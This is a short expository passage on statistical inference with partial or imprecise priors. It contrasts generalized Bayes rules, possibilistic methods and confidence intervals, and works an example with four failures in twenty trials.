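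Martin's *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) shows that generalized Bayes' rule controls errors relative to the chosen set of priors. This guarantee is stronger than a single prior's, which requires that one prior to be right, because it holds if the true value comes from any distribution in the set. It gives no protection if every prior in the set is wrong.

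The possibilistic methods in Martin's 2025 review need no prior. They give lower and upper probabilities that meet the Martin–Liu condition whatever the true value is, as long as the data model is correct. Confidence regions are a simple version of these methods. After four failures in 20 trials, the exact 95% confidence interval is 6% to 44%, while the union of the intervals from the experts' priors is 1% to 30%. The confidence interval is reliable even if the experts were wrong, but it makes no use of their knowledge if they were right.

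Other methods try to use partial prior information while still controlling errors. *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* (2025) compares one of them with a single-prior Bayesian method in simulations. The Bayesian method's coverage sometimes fell far below its target. The other method's guarantee holds only if the truth is drawn from a distribution that fits the partial prior, so its users still have to defend their set of priors.
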